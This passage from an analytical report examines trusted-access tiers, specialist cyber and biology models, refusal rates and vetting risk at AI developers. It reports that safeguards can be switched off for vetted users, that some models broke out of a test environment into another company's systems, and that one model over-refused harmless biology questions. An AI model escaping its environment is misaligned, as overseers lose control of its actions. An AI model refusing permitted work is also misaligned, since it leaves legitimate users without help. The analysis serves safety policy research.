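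GPT-Rosalind-6 also did much better than its predecessor at legitimate work. Its score rose from 28.9% to 49.6% in medicinal chemistry, from 16.7% to 37.7% in analysing genomic data, and from 44.0% to 61.3% on tasks supplied by working scientists. These are OpenAI's own results at the highest reasoning budget it tested. The improvement came mainly from using a newer general model, since OpenAI did no further biology training. One generation of general progress helped more than the specialist training OpenAI had given GPT-5.5. This gives developers a commercial reason to keep selling the general model under a specialist's name, although a better teacher model should also produce better student models.

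OpenAI rates GPT-Rosalind-6 High in biology and Critical in cybersecurity, the top level on its scale, because Astra is Critical too. A laboratory that wants help with medicinal chemistry therefore receives one of the most capable hacking models, along with whatever cyber safeguards OpenAI keeps on it. A student distilled for medicinal chemistry would not need that ability. This is the strongest argument from the Rosalind series for real narrowing, because vetting a laboratory's competence in biology gives little assurance about what an employee might do with a hacking tool.

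Outside testers have seen the same separation between ability and safeguards. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio tested four variants of one OpenAI model that differed only in their safeguards. All four scored between about 59% and 62% on its virology test, which leaves out refused questions, compared with an average of 21.6% for human experts. When asked for help evading the checks that companies run on orders for synthetic DNA, the variants with full production safeguards refused every request, while an early variant with its biology classifiers switched off refused 2.1%.

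OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request even without the classifiers. SecureBio applies this result to trusted access, where a developer may switch off the classifiers for approved customers. If the classifiers provided nearly all the protection, switching them off removes nearly all of it at once. The model itself therefore has to refuse the few requests that nobody should be able to make, not even people with a good reason for being in the programme.

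### The restricted cyber models

OpenAI's security models began in the same way. AlternativeTo's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.4-Cyber, its response to Anthropic’s Mythos for cybersecurity* describes the first, from April 2026, as a version of GPT-5.4 that is less likely to refuse legitimate security work and has an added ability to analyse compiled programs. GPT-5.5-Cyber followed, then GPT-5.6-Cyber in August and GPT-6 Cyber in November.

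OpenAI distributes them through a programme called Daybreak, which it split into two tiers in August. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the general models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work, such as reviewing code or investigating an intrusion. Daybreak Red offers the models OpenAI has trained for security, which customers may use to find flaws, prove they are exploitable and test systems with permission.

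*OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber model as AI cyber breaches surge* (Shivam, 2026) reports the results of an OpenAI test made up of advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or getting past a login check.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
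| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95% |

GPT-5.6-Cyber started from GPT-5.6 Sol, so most of the jump from 1.5% to 95% probably comes from greater willingness to do the tasks. On the same tasks, a defender who passed the checks for Daybreak Blue gained half a percentage point. That is defensible for a tier that doesn't cover offensive work, but a defender who needs to prove that a flaw is real gets almost nothing from the tier.

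According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026), the newest model, GPT-6 Cyber, is a version of Astra that OpenAI trained for security work, and it beat Astra on most cyber tasks, including those that Astra did not refuse. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber found 40.3% of the weaknesses in a website security test, while Astra found 32%. The specialist training therefore raised $C$, an attacker's chance of success with the model's help, as well as the share of requests that the model accepts. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber Critical, up from High for GPT-5.6-Cyber.

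GPT-6 Cyber is a specialist with deeper skill in cybersecurity on top of broad general abilities. A narrow student would have only the cybersecurity skill, which is hazardous even on its own.

OpenAI's Linux project shows how hazardous a specialist model can be. GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 flaws in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and produced working exploits for 948 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol produced 166 with the same testing system. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) cites a TechCrunch figure of $1.2 million for the whole effort, or roughly $1,270 for each working exploit. OpenAI sent the maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed repairs. A criminal group with the same model could afford to look for a few dozen exploitable flaws and would report none of them.

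One safeguard in GPT-6 Cyber resembles a scope limit and seems to work well against the model's own mistakes. When OpenAI tempted the model with a service outside its permitted targets, it left the service alone in 99.93% of tests without special instructions, compared with 94.49% for its predecessor. With the instructions, it left the service alone in every test. OpenAI ran these tests after a summer in which its models had broken out of their testing environment and into another company's systems. The safeguard keeps the agent within the limits its user has set, so it gives no protection against a user who permits harmful targets.

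### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic separates a model's ability from users' access to it. Security professionals can apply to its Cyber Verification Program for looser safeguards. According to the programme's help page, every tier includes the Claude Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, and only the safeguards differ. Mythos is Anthropic's most cyber-capable model family. Until October 2026 it had gone mainly to a small group of organisations in a scheme called Project Glasswing, which Anthropic then merged into the programme.

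Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes the three tiers. Defense Access covers incident investigation, analysis of malicious software, and finding and confirming flaws. Businesses, universities, maintainers of free software and individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws can apply for it. Red Team Access adds penetration testing and simulated attacks, and is open only to organisations. Specialized Access has the fewest blocks and is for a small group of organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids, flight systems and the networks banks use to pay one another.

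Anthropic tested the arrangement by running Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, a benchmark that requires a model to plan and carry out a multi-stage cyber operation. The model attempted each of ten challenges five times under each set of safeguards.

| Access | Trials blocked | Trials completed |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46, at some point | 4 |
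| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 |

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) adds that the model completes 67.6% of trials without safeguards. Under Red Team Access it completed 34 trials, or 68%, so customers in that tier got essentially the model's full ability on these tasks. Opus 5.5 went from no successes to 34 with no change to its weights.

The top row is a good result for the general assistant. Anthropic stopped every trial without removing any ability, and the public can still use Claude to review code and find flaws in source code they own, according to a company statement quoted by Help Net Security. But CyScenarioBench tests ability, so it is weak evidence about an attacker who disguises a request or uses a jailbreak. Even zero successes in 50 independent attempts would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%, and five attempts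 at the same challenge are not independent.

The Defense Access row is harder to judge. That tier largely excludes multistage attacks, so the 46 blocks mostly show that the safeguards work as intended. The row doesn't measure how often they interrupt the work the tier is meant for, such as confirming a flaw in a customer's own system. That number would be more useful to defenders and to anyone comparing the tier with a code-security student.

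Red Team Access also keeps some real-time blocks that the benchmark never triggered. Anthropic still stops actions that could cause physical harm or widespread disruption, such as deploying ransomware. This limit is more precise than a narrow student can offer, because deploying ransomware and testing a network's defences need many of the same abilities. A classifier may be able to distinguish them by what the user is doing.

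Public users get different Claude models. Nex Panamá's *Anthropic lanza una ampliación del programa de verificación cibernética*, a Spanish version of Anthropic's announcement, lists Fable 5.1 among the generally available models, whose conservative safeguards block most malicious cyber activity. Anthropic documents Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in a single model card, which suggests that they are closely related but does not establish that they share weights.

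Google has taken the same approach with a version of its Gemini Flash models for security work. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, an analyst's note from September, observes that all three companies now reserve their most cyber-capable configurations for vetted defenders, so the versions businesses can buy off the shelf are deliberately less capable. The table compares the other two companies' products for vetted users.

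| Product | Starting point | Training in the field | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | Yes | Approved life-sciences organisations |
| GPT-Rosalind-6 | GPT-6 Astra | None | Approved life-sciences organisations |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | Daybreak Red customers |
| GPT-6 Cyber | GPT-6 Astra | Yes | Selected Daybreak Red customers at first |
| Claude in the Cyber Verification Program | Claude Mythos, Opus and Sonnet | None for the programme | Verified defenders, in three tiers |

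None of the five is a small model distilled for one job. A smaller version of the flagship would not have been a sufficient safeguard either, since even GPT-6 Luna needs special safeguards in biology and cybersecurity.

Anthropic has tried one arrangement that is closer to a bounded service. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that Mythos 5 was available inside the company's security product, Claude Security, and would soon be available inside partners' defence tools. More defenders could then benefit from the model without talking to it directly. Such a product limits what users can do with a very capable model, and its safety depends on how much freedom the interface leaves them. A tool that accepts a company's own code and returns a list of repairs leaves much less freedom than one with an open text box.

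### What the restrictions cost

The clearest measurements of what the public loses come from biology. SecureBio's refusal test contains 542 prompts, which experts with doctorates wrote and sorted into three groups: the highest-risk topics, which SecureBio would restrict; risky topics that verified researchers should be able to ask about; and harmless or borderline biology that should be open to everyone. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 answered only 37.3% of the harmless or borderline prompts on 29 October and 56.7% a week later. Its refusal rate on the riskier prompts stayed near 99%.

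The quick improvement suggests that many of the earlier refusals did not make the model safer. Even after it, Opus 5.5 refused more than four in ten questions that SecureBio thinks anyone should be able to ask. By contrast, xAI's Grok 4.7 answered 97% to 99% of the harmless prompts, but its refusal rate for the riskier ones fell from 88.5% to about 80% in a month. SecureBio attributes both changes to blocks by the system around the model. A developer can change these blocks in a week without telling anyone, whereas the gaps in a student model's knowledge stay the same from week to week. Such quick changes are convenient when a filter is too strict but worrying when they make it too loose.

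Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many security workers were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. The Vanguard USA cites TechCrunch on researchers who object to Daybreak Blue in particular, saying its limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. OpenAI's own results support these complaints. On one exploit-writing benchmark, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks, while Astra under Daybreak Blue refused all of them.

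Vesti.bg's *Твърде опасен за хората?*, a Bulgarian account of a TIME article from April, quotes James Diggans, who works on biosecurity at the DNA-synthesis company Twist Bioscience. He finds the refusals frustrating but thinks they are the right decision.

Vetting delays some users and excludes others. Anthropic aims to answer applications for Defense Access within a few days, but a review for Red Team Access may take weeks, and individual penetration testers aren't eligible for that tier. Applicants for GPT-Rosalind must be organisations with research governance and access controls. Eligible organisations worldwide have been able to apply since September, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). A small laboratory without a compliance office may still struggle to qualify, though it is the kind of customer that would benefit most from an unrestricted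 but harmless student model.

These programmes also reduce customers' privacy, because a developer has to keep records of what customers type to detect misuse. For a security team, those records include unpublished flaws in its own systems, and for a drug company they include unpublished research. Anthropic's programme requires customers to let it retain data. The company plans to let eligible businesses store the data in cloud infrastructure that they control. Until that system is ready, it exempts organisations that already had approval to use Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1 with no retention. The exemption is understandable, but it means that Anthropic lacks the long record of requests on which Greenblatt's scheme of weak monitors and permanent bans relies, for customers who are using some of its most capable models.

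Trusted access also raises the question of who decides which users qualify. The same TIME article quotes Mark DeSaulnier, a Democratic congressman, who thinks the federal government has a role in the decision. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, compares leaving it to companies to letting them choose how much pollution to put in drinking water. Anthropic has since begun vetting each member of its top tier, Specialized Access, together with the US government, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. The government has information that a private company lacks, but its involvement means that a European or Asian grid operator would need, in effect, American approval to use the strongest tool on its own network. A harmless student model for translation avoids this question because nobody has to approve its users.

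Trusted access has also supported a large volume of defensive work. Partners in Project Glasswing found at least 129,000 verified flaws in their systems between April and July, and Anthropic found another 5,500 in free software by October. Anthropic considers the figures an undercount because they come from a survey of only some partners. The figures are still hard to interpret because nobody reports how many flaws the same teams would have found with public models or older tools. Even after a heavy discount for this, tens of thousands of repaired or repairable flaws remain, and a code-security student model with its best abilities removed would probably have found fewer of them.

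### Vetting errors

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published an error rate for its vetting, so any estimate of the effect of mistakes has to rest on assumptions. An attacker can get into a programme by lying on the application, stealing an approved account or working for an approved customer. OpenAI began requiring hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts in September, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model* (2026). The keys should make accounts much harder to steal, but they don't stop insiders. The North Korean remote workers whom Anthropic reported in 2025 are a reminder that an approved company can employ the wrong person.

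With a vetted tier, the earlier model's $p$, the chance that hazardous help gets through, has two parts:

$$p = q\,p_{\text{in}} + (1-q)\,p_{\text{out}}$$

Here $q$ is the chance that the attacker gets vetted access, $p_{\text{in}}$ is the chance that help gets through with that access, and $p_{\text{out}}$ is the chance that help gets through the public product. The table uses the earlier invented values for the general model ($C = 0.8$, $B = 0.4$ and $p_{\text{out}} = 0.05$) and assumes $p_{\text{in}} = 0.9$. The narrow student in the last row gives an attacker no useful help.

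| Public product | Vetted tier | Expected gain if $q = 0.02$ | Expected gain if $q = 0.10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded general assistant | None | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Guarded general assistant | Full model | 0.027 | 0.054 |
| Narrow student | Full model | 0.007 | 0.036 |

If vetting stops 98% of attackers, adding a vetted tier to a guarded public assistant raises the total risk by about a third. Replacing the public assistant with a narrow student then cuts the risk to about a quarter of that total. If vetting stops only 90%, most of the risk comes through the vetted tier, where the narrow student offers no protection. A narrow student with a vetted tier is safer than a guarded assistant alone only if fewer than about one attacker in 18 gets through vetting.

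The right value of $q$ depends on the attacker. A lone amateur has almost no chance of passing for a research institute, while a state can set up a company or recruit an employee. Coaching helps amateurs most, so vetting works best on them. Monitoring inside the programme matters more for states, because it lowers $p_{\text{in}}$ after vetting has failed.

### Open-weight models and the length of a head start

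Both the vetted tier and the narrow student lose value if an attacker can download an equivalent model. SecureBio estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months in biology. If the gap is similar in hacking, restricting a model gives defenders about four months to find and repair flaws before attackers can get an equivalent. Anthropic first restricted Mythos in April and opened it to a wide group of verified defenders in October, so many of them may have received it after attackers could get something nearly as good as the April version.

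The researchers who complained about Daybreak Blue are partly right. The restriction denies defenders the advantage that a better closed model would have given them, but it does not leave them with less than attackers have, because both can download the same open-weight model. The loss is larger for a hospital or a small software project, which is unlikely to run an unguarded model on its own machines.

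Open models raise $B$, so narrowing helps most while the developer's general model is well ahead of anything people can download. That is also when customers will most resent losing the general model.

### Narrow students as the public tier

The developers have built the upper tiers of such a system, but the lowest tier is still a general assistant. Narrow students could take over part of that tier's work. In biology, access could follow SecureBio's three groups of prompts. Nobody would get help with the highest-risk topics. Verified researchers would get the dual-use material through a service such as GPT-Rosalind. For ordinary biology, everyone could use a laboratory-protocol student distilled into a base model without dangerous virology.

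The public would benefit from fewer refusals. Opus 5.5 refused so many harmless questions because a model that knows virology needs a strict classifier for anything near the subject. A student without that knowledge could run with a looser classifier. This assumes that the filtering keeps the knowledge out, that the student is still good at routine work close to the missing subject, and that users can neither retrain it nor supply the missing knowledge by pasting in documents.

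The division is less clear in code security. Anyone can already use Anthropic's general models to look for new flaws in their own source code, so a public student that could only repair known flaws would be worse for those users unless it were much cheaper or interrupted them much less.

Few customers would accept losing the general assistant, so a developer could use the students alongside it. When a classifier flags a borderline biology question, the service could return the filtered student's answer instead of refusing, as it does today. A biology student or technician with an honest question would usually get something useful. An attacker whose question was flagged would reach a model with little hazardous knowledge, but one who evaded the classifier would still reach the full model. The developer would have to maintain two models for the subject, though removable modules, if they work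 at full size, would let it serve both versions from a single training run. It could test the system by counting how many of SecureBio's harmless prompts get a good answer.
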